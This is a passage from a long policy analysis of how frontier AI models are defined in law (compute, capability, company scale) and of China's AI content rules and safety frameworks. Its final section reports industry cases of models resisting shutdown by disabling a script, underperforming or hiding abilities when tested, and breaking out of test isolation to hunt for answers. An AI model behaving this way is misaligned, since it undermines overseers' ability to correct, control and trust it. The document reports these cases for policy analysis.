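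Narayanan and Kapoor are not quite consistent. They call misalignment a speculative risk because research could show whether it is real, yet they expect that evidence cannot settle the two camps' differences. Perhaps both are true, if each camp trusts different research. They advise preferring policies that people with many outlooks can accept and that do no harm if the underlying assumptions turn out to be wrong. Disclosure and accident reporting meet that test fairly easily, but blocking a release does not, and arguing about premises will not change that for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

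Argument also cannot establish whether a particular law would work, since a category that looks sensible on paper may be impossible to define or enforce. It also cannot establish what happens inside the companies. Carlucci and colleagues point out that only the developers have the records needed to tell whether safeguards are weakening. A government that wants better evidence before it regulates frontier models may first have to require their developers to provide some.

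## How a law decides which models count as frontier

Any duty on frontier developers, even one as light as publishing a safety plan, requires a rule about who must comply. A law can base that rule on the computation used to make a model, the model's capabilities, or the size of the company behind it, or it can let a regulator choose models individually. Most legislators have started with computation, which is the easiest criterion to write down, but recent evidence suggests that it works less well than they hoped.

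### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per token for each parameter in use. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters.

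For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25. That is well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of California's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the law covered the model. V3 competed with leading American models of its day, so a strong model could fall below both thresholds two years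 ago.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of the total that a law counts. It covers the main training run, while California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The EU AI Act's recitals also mention computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer close to a threshold would have to rely on its own records.

### The lines in force

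| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | The European Commission can add models below the line; a developer can argue that a model above it should not count |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, including affiliates, for the full duties | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | None for commercial developers |
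| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10^26 | None for the safety duties | The system must also be technically advanced and able to affect people seriously |

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the higher threshold remained in use. By July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) was describing it as a standard for extra scrutiny.

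California added its revenue test late. An analysis for the California Assembly in July 2025 proposed a threshold of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A developer that crosses only the compute threshold has lighter duties. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a test based on how much a developer had spent on computation. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Later amendments aligned New York's compute and revenue tests with California's.

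### Why legislators chose compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More computation has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate the amount of computation before training starts, unlike test results, and data centre owners can help check it. Because large training runs are expensive, most companies fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The developer's obligations would then depend on other evidence, since they did not think compute could show that a model was dangerous.

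*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that dangerous-capability evaluations can miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. A compute threshold at least does not require the regulator to predict what will go wrong.

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters released a year earlier, in 2023. By the 6ND formula, training the Llama model took about a fifth as much computation. Such rules might one day apply to Cohere, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two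 models.

Hooker and the defenders of compute disagree less than their titles suggest. She wanted thresholds that change as the field does, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor convened, accepts most of her criticisms, including that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. It still concludes that compute may work best as a cheap initial filter and that no law should rely on it alone, but California then passed a law that defines frontier models by compute alone.

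### What efficiency does to a fixed number

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the computation after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. An ability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, which is below even the EU's threshold.

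The sixfold figure is an average across general tests, and the rate for a particular skill, such as hacking, may differ. But the conclusion holds even at a much lower rate. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of nine in two years, and an ability that took 10^26 operations would then need only 1.1 × 10^25.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the long-run trend at a doubling roughly every six months, or sixteenfold in two years. A threshold of 10^25 should therefore rise to 1.6 × 10^26 after two years if the law is meant to cover only the handful of most advanced models, but fall to 2.8 × 10^23 if it is meant to cover every model with certain dangerous abilities. These figures differ by a factor of more than 500. The word "frontier" suggests the first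 aim and "public safety" the second, and a legislature that sets a single threshold chooses between them, even if unintentionally.

New evidence suggests that the first problem, models falling below the threshold, is already occurring. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability.

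*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic that the totals include reinforcement learning, so the company did not get under 10^26 by leaving out part of the training. In reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If he is right, California's threshold still covers the company's most powerful models, and Anthropic remains a covered developer. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to its smaller models, even those among the best in the world at something.

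Efficiency gains make the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations look better, since a model could use a fifth of 10^26 and still be above it. The threshold covers more and more models, as people who thought it too strict predicted when the EU adopted it in 2024, but the EU now has a reason to want that wider coverage.

### What the count leaves out

A model can also become more capable after training if its developer lets it work longer on each problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy becoming unreliable, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have both become more important. California's compute total includes reinforcement learning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing rules and found that no compute threshold now in force counts the compute used to run a model.

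*Beyond Training* also lists four ways, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier-level model while staying under a threshold:

- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists;
- reuse components of existing models;
- expand an existing model into a larger one;
- spend unusually large amounts of computation when the model runs.

How well compute thresholds work depends partly on how they are drafted. California's total includes the original training run and later changes, so a developer that fine-tunes its own model does not restart the count. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know how much computation went into it. Distillation is harder to deal with because the small model's total can be tiny even though training it required a huge model.

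Heim and Koessler thought outsiders could verify developers' compute use, and in principle data-centre operators could report large jobs. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that, in practice, regulators depend on figures supplied by developers and have no independent technical means of confirming them. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that well-informed outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's compute, so they could presumably underestimate another developer's.

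### Measuring what the model can do

Regulators could instead test the model, as the leading companies already do under their own safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie stronger safeguards to levels of capability, while regulators have used compute as a stand-in for capability.

One type of definition compares models with each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Both definitions move with the field, so no one has to keep updating a numerical threshold. However, a model can leave the category because its rivals improved, even though it is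 as dangerous as before. And if publicly available models trail the best by only a few months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a one-year window would include many developers.

The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organisation, also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. Contributors to its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* report include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and researchers at Cambridge. Its definition covers leading models in specialised fields, so it could include the drug-discovery program that the 2023 definition by Anderljung and colleagues leaves out. The report isn't law, and its definition would make poor law as written, because a company could not tell from it whether its model counted as frontier. The report does recommend setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that are widespread and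 hard to reverse, and testing for those thresholds before deployment.

A threshold based on test scores would be closer to what legislators care about than any count of operations. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the rule cannot apply at the start of training. It also gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly if only a high score brings legal duties. Scores are even less reliable when models can recognise that they are being tested. A regulator could send in its own testers so that it does not depend on the developer's effort, but it would first have to know which developers to visit, and compute is a good way to identify them.

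In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But it is measured before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Both men were discussing limits that companies might set for themselves. A law would also have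 to specify whose text to measure loss on, since some texts are easier to predict than others.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, that the law should target developers rather than individual models. They suggested covering companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount, for example $1 billion. Those companies would have duties covering all their frontier work, including security, unreleased models and how staff use them. A company could not avoid these duties by training a model just under a compute threshold. The approach also fits Kwon and Casper's concern that a system used only inside a company may be dangerous.

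Recent figures support their case. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A single training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed. That is less than 2% of the quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on serving customers, so the total is a poor measure of research. Still, the company's accounts clearly show that it is a large developer, which might not be clear from one of its models alone.

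Some American proposals define coverage by a developer's spending or scale. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes it, has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A proposed California ballot measure would have a state commission regulate "frontier AI companies", defined by their scale and by substantial AI research in the state (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The Reason Foundation worries that each state will invent its own definition and developers will have to follow a dozen of them. That concern about differing definitions is fair, but it doesn't show which one is best.

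*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" in present conditions. Some of them would clearly select the wrong companies. A revenue test would exempt a new laboratory that has billions from investors but no product to sell yet, and a headcount test would cover a supermarket chain that trains a small model to forecast demand. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test handles both cases better because it is based on research spending.

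A company threshold does much less about a small company with a very good model. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. That would have just exceeded Michigan's $5 million threshold for a single model, but a company that spends little overall can stay below any spending threshold high enough to exempt startups. If it then publishes the model's parameters, the company's size doesn't affect how much harm others can do with them. A company threshold is therefore best suited to harm and loss of control inside large laboratories, and weakest against the spread of open-weight models.

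### Letting a regulator decide

The EU's AI Act partly addresses the DeepSeek problem. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is equally capable or has a comparable impact. The Commission may consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other factors. It may also consider the model's impact on the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

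Designation lets a regulator act on whatever evidence it has about a model, but it requires staff, access to information and a willingness to confront large companies. Developers don't learn that they are covered until the regulator tells them, which may be after the model is public. A government could also abuse the power, which is why Amodei wanted protections against political favouritism in his proposal to let the state block releases.

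Governments also differ over who may change the compute threshold. The European Commission can do so through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. According to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the threshold, but the version that reached the governor only allowed the Department of Technology to recommend new legislation. Because efficiency is improving severalfold a year, a threshold can become outdated while a legislature considers changing it.

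Which companies the law should cover is still an open question in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the choices that will shape the law's effect for years. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom's office recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the frontier definition matter less (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

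If compute is to remain the first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, catching dangerous models matters more than sparing harmless ones. A developer whose harmless model is flagged has to do some paperwork and perhaps a round of tests, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may never be examined by the regulator at all. By that reasoning, a threshold of 10^26 is now too high, and 10^25 is defensible only as long as someone has the power and staff to go after models below it.

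## China's binding rules and the content tests they impose

The rules that created China's AI filing system set no compute threshold. To file, a public AI service submits a security assessment and joins a government register. A service must file if it could sway public opinion or move people to act together, whatever the size of its model.

The texts of these rules show who has which duties, which services they cover and which harms worried the drafters, but not what officials enforce. For example, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to spread "positive energy". The Carnegie Endowment, in a history of Chinese AI policy, considers that provision and many others too vague to enforce.

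### Six rules and the harms behind them

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the first of these rules with three other agencies. The rule has applied since March 2022 to recommendation algorithms, the programs that decide which posts, products or jobs people see. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials feared that personalised feeds would push aside the stories the party wanted everyone to read. The English text in *Translation* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, shows that the rule also addresses consumer and labour problems. Companies may not use algorithms to get people addicted, to fake likes and accounts, or to unfairly charge customers different prices based on their habits. Companies that assign work through an app must protect workers' pay and rest. The final text dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags that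 had appeared in an earlier draft.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for media that AI generates or alters, followed in January 2023. Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post reported that the regulator was worried about scams, rumours and disinformation. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, ban fake news and require providers to check users' real identities. If a tool can edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get their consent, so the rule relies on the user's honesty.

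The rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 and are the core of the system. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists "core socialist values" first among its duties and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect copyright, privacy and reputation. The law treats the provider as the producer of the content, much like a publisher. A provider that finds illegal output must stop generating it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities.

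The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, would have required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied against the draft, and scholars published suggestions for softening it. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy.

The deep synthesis rules already required conspicuous labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and the generative AI rules repeated the duty for images and video. Measures in force since September 2025 set out how providers must add the labels and what platforms must check. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes Zhang Linghan, a law professor, who describes the aim as curbing false and harmful information and making it traceable. AGORA's *Measures for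 Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find none but detect other traces of AI, they mark the file as suspected AI content. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

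The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI that mainly promotes the technology. The law firm Linklaters (2025) describes the clause as support for research, algorithms, training data and computing power. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that some legislators and members of the public had also asked for stronger risk prevention. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that the amendment also raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties. The higher fines may matter more to AI companies than the AI clause, because the generative AI measures refer regulators to the Cybersecurity Law, among other laws, for penalties.

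The CAC and four other agencies issued the newest rule, on AI companions, in April 2026, and it took effect in July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation, explains that the rule applies to services offering "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tutoring bots and office assistants. Providers must intervene when a user is at high risk, for example of suicide, and notify a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a human to take over the conversation. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent.

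This last rule does not fit either of the two aims of AI safety very well. A companion chatbot could make a lonely teenager dependent on it over several months without producing one forbidden sentence, so a filter would miss the harm. The chatbot also would not need an especially capable model.

### Which services have to file

The generative AI measures require a security assessment and filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) shows that earlier rules on internet services defined this phrase to cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite them to "engage in specific activities". A general-purpose chatbot fits this last category fairly easily. A public tool that only draws knitting patterns arguably does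 not, although the content rules would still apply to it.

Under the 2018 rules, companies must also explain how they would prevent "losing control over social mobilization". This refers to the state's control over crowds, not operators' control over an AI system.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), by Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, concludes that China classifies AI risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, not by its potential to harm individual rights. This correctly describes what triggers the filing requirement. Once a service is covered, its provider must also deal with discrimination, privacy and copyright.

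The exemption for non-public use is just as important. Article 2 of the generative AI measures excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could train a model with exceptional hacking skills, and let its own staff and agents use it, without filing anything under these measures. The measures also do not cover the agent that leaves its developer's test, because it has not been offered to the public.

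Offering a model to the public through a programming interface still counts as providing a service, so a company cannot avoid filing just by not having an app. The rules are less clear for open-weight models, because the measures regulate services and someone who posts a model's parameters for others to download may not be providing one. Under the 2024 technical requirements, providers that built on another company's foundation model had to use one that had already gone through filing, which partly closed this gap. The national standard that replaced those requirements in 2025 has no such clause.

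China's ethics review measures do apply before launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions finalised them in April 2026, according to Concordia AI. Universities, research institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. How much the measures add will depend on supporting standards that official institutes are still developing.

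### One chatbot's route through filing

Suppose a company wants to offer the public a text chatbot in Chinese and English, using a model it trained itself. The detailed requirements it would face first appeared in TC260-003, a technical document published in February 2024 by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is an English translation. The successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk.

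Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing copyright;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine, namely gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness.

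The numbers in the following steps are the same in both documents, and CSET's translation of the 2025 standard gives them in full.

1. The company samples each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and rejects a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks the combined data. At least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be clean, and at least 98% of a software-checked sample of a tenth of the data.
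2. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and updates them every week. The required minimum for each risk adds up to only 2,500, so the company chooses what most of the list covers.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
4. It draws random samples from these question banks, puts them to the model and counts the acceptable answers and the refusals.
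5. It writes an assessment report. Under the 2024 document, three responsible people sign it: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the legal assessment. (The legal representative can fill two of these roles.)
6. It sends the report to the local internet regulator and the police through a national online platform before launch. It also registers its algorithm with the CAC's filing system and supplies material on how it labels its outputs.
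7. Officials review the report on paper. They can order the company to repeat the assessment or can inspect its offices, and provincial officials call in experts if they see a major risk. If the algorithm filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a number, which the company displays in its app.
8. After launch, the company monitors what users type in and assesses the model again after each important update.

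The texts give companies some leeway on when they register and on whether they fully meet the requirements. The 2022 rules allow a company to register its algorithm up to ten working days after launch, whereas the China Media Project says a company must complete filing before it can legally launch a model. The 2024 document allows a report to conclude that a service only partly meets the requirements, as long as the company explains why and sets out a plan. The document does not specify how officials treat such a report.

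### A pass and a fail

The table shows the test results of two invented chatbots. Each must meet all four requirements.

| Test | Requirement | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by hand | At least 900 of 1,000 | 930 | 985 |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 | 915 | 990 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 | 288 | 299 |
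| Refusals of questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 | 12 | 24 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

Chatbot A passes although 7% of its hand-checked answers contain something on the list of risks. Chatbot B gives far fewer bad answers but fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer, above the limit of 5%. (The 2024 document required a third sample of 1,000 answers, because it counted checks by keyword and checks by a classification model separately.)

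The limit on refusals also applies to politics, because the questions that a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot comply by having its chatbot refuse all political questions, and needs to train it to give acceptable answers. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The sample test set that includes the question about Taiwan treats such efforts as "undermining national unity". The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended no programmes and described the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also praised the government's work. This test of one question on three models illustrates the incentive but does not measure its effect.

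Neither document sets a separate pass mark for each risk, so a model could fail every question about one risk and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions needs to contain only 50 about inciting subversion, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. Its bank of 500 questions needs only 20 about subversion, so a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model that answered those 12 and refused the rest would score 96%. No Chinese official would knowingly approve such a model, which suggests that the review of the report and any tests officials run themselves matter more than the scores.

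The company also writes its own questions. The 2025 standard encourages developers to improve their models with questions that provoke risky answers, but does not require them to keep those questions out of the final test. Chance also affects the result. A model that would refuse 93% of a very large pool of forbidden questions has about a one in ten chance of refusing at least 285 of a random 300.

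Levy and Perl cite experiments in which trivial changes to the wording or format of a prompt switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. That is larger than the margin by which Chatbot A passed its refusal tests. A pass shows that a model did well on one company's questions in one wording, but gives little evidence of how it would respond to a user trying to get around its refusals.

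Both documents define model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a company cannot use a keyword filter to remove bad answers before they are counted. This makes the test stricter than a check on the finished service would be. It also makes the 90% mark easier to understand, since the filters are applied afterward.

### The missing paragraph on long-term risks

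TC260-003 was mostly about content, data and service management, but its general provisions told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They also told providers to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

The paragraph on self-replication and weapons had little practical force because it was in chapter 4, and the assessment only had to cover chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore submit a complete report without mentioning either. The document also contained no test or threshold for these abilities, and no instructions for handling a model that had them.

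GB/T 45654-2025 has no equivalent paragraph. Its list of 31 risks does not mention weapons or malware, although an assessor could probably count instructions for making a pathogen under terrorism, danger to health or other illegal content. Self-replication and deception by a model do not fit anywhere on the list.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework and other guidance still discuss these risks, so the deletion does not prove that officials lost interest in them. The drafters may simply have removed what they could not turn into a test, since the 2025 standard pairs its requirements with a method for checking them and nobody could check a general instruction to be cautious. The standard also dropped a duty to assess the supply of chips and a fixed rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal material. It added checks for backdoors (hidden flaws that let someone trigger harmful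 behaviour) and a section on models that run on people's own devices. The standard that companies use for filing now covers systemic risk less than the document it replaced.

### Why the state put content first

The motive for China's binding rules was the Communist Party's wish to keep control over information. Timing and bureaucracy help explain why this concern led to binding rules while others did not.

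In the Carnegie Endowment's account, the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, when the aim was growth and there was little regulation. By the early 2020s, algorithms were selecting news and entertainment for hundreds of millions of people, so they already threatened official messaging. The CAC had relevant experience from regulating online content, and it used the government's crackdown on technology companies to expand its role. Leaders also believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, so they thought strict rules would do the country little harm.

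ChatGPT undermined that confidence in November 2022, when the Chinese economy was weak. The government softened its draft on generative AI and gave the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, a larger role. Zhang Linghan expressed the new mood in an article titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Content rules survived in a milder form, but the government would have found it much harder to justify adding expensive tests for dangers that Chinese models did not yet seem to pose.

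This account explains the sequence well, but it relies on outsiders' reading of Chinese politics. The legal texts show that content came first and that the final rules were milder than the draft, but not which argument persuaded the leadership.

### Could filing also cover capabilities?

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC built a register for recommendation algorithms, learned from it what information was useful, and later adapted it for generative AI. Regulators could extend the filing system again to cover models' capabilities as well as their outputs, building on the existing register of providers and review before launch. The generative AI measures also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help.

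The deep synthesis rules also contain a small precedent for regulating by capability. A company whose tool can generate or edit faces or voices must carry out a security assessment, whether or not anyone has misused the tool. The same duty applies to companies that supply the technology to other providers.

The tests would need to change completely. A 90% pass rate is tolerable for insults or copyright violations, where one bad answer does limited damage, but not for working instructions for a pathogen. Testers would have to remove the model's refusals, give it tools and set it difficult tasks in biology or hacking. A bank of questions about forbidden content cannot replace those tasks. The CAC would need specialists in those fields. The change would also give more power over AI development to an agency that, according to the China Media Project, is directly under the party's propaganda department,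 so people who accept the need for capability tests might reasonably want someone else to run them.

New tests would not remove the exemption for non-public use. They could stop a company from launching a chatbot that helps people make weapons. But to cover a model that its developer uses only internally, or an agent that escapes during testing, the government would have to require developers to file before they offer a public service.

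## Loss of control in China's guidance documents and planned law

A Chinese company does not have to file anything under the generative AI measures for a powerful model it keeps in-house, and the content tests do not cover self-replication or deception. Chinese officials and scientists have written a good deal about those dangers, but mostly in non-binding documents. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's survey of the field, Ng sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Almost everything the authorities have published on loss of control is at the voluntary end.

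The fullest statement on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee behind the content standard. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024, during China's cybersecurity week. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes, companies and the CAC's data and technology centre helped draft it under the CAC's guidance.

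### Three versions of one framework

Every version sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computing equipment, and application risks come from how people use or misuse the technology. In 2025 TC260 added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society such as lost jobs.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* listed loss of control under application risks, as the last item in a group on ethics. The drafters thought that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. Their technical measures for the ethics group were filtering training data for discrimination and preparing emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Emergency controls would help if a city's AI traffic system failed, but would do little about a model that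 had copied itself onto other people's computers. Still, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted at the time that the framework discussed frontier risks at some length.

The 2025 version made the scenario more dramatic. It described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might gather resources, replicate and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected this principle with human survival and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". The scenario is hard to act on because a company would need a way to tell that a leap had begun.

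| Loss of control in the framework | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the classification | Application risks, under ethics | Derivative risks | Model risks, cybersecurity risks and derivative risks |
| When it might happen | In the future | In the future, after a sudden leap | Partly now, in tests |
| What the AI might do | Acquire resources, copy itself, seek power | The same | Also refuse shutdown, hide its abilities, attack outside systems |
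| Response | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | A principle of preventing loss of control | The same principle, with more on agents and an appendix on managing their risks |

### What version 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour deviates from expectation" among the ordinary defects of models, next to hallucination and unreliable safeguards. A model trying to finish a task may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

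A boxed note gives examples from industry reports. One model changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working. Others deliberately performed worse or disguised what they had done when they detected that they were being tested. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolation and entered real systems elsewhere.

The note names no company, but the last example closely resembles an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for material about the test they were taking. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, compared the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

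Reclassifying these behaviours from ethical issues to model defects matters because developers can test for defects. A tester can give today's model a shutdown command and see whether it complies, but cannot test whether it will someday try to take over the world.

Version 3.0 still counts the older worry, escape from human control, as a possible derivative risk. The two entries match a distinction in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which found no settled definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese, the word for it (*shikong*, 失控) can mean that a machine no longer follows the rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer steer it. A model that cheats on a test is out of control only in the first sense, and Stix and her colleagues would probably call the cheating a deviation.

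The drafters write in the preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. They call for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. They give no figures for the trend, so the passage is not evidence that AI is improving itself quickly, but it is an unusually direct warning from a committee that works under China's internet regulator.

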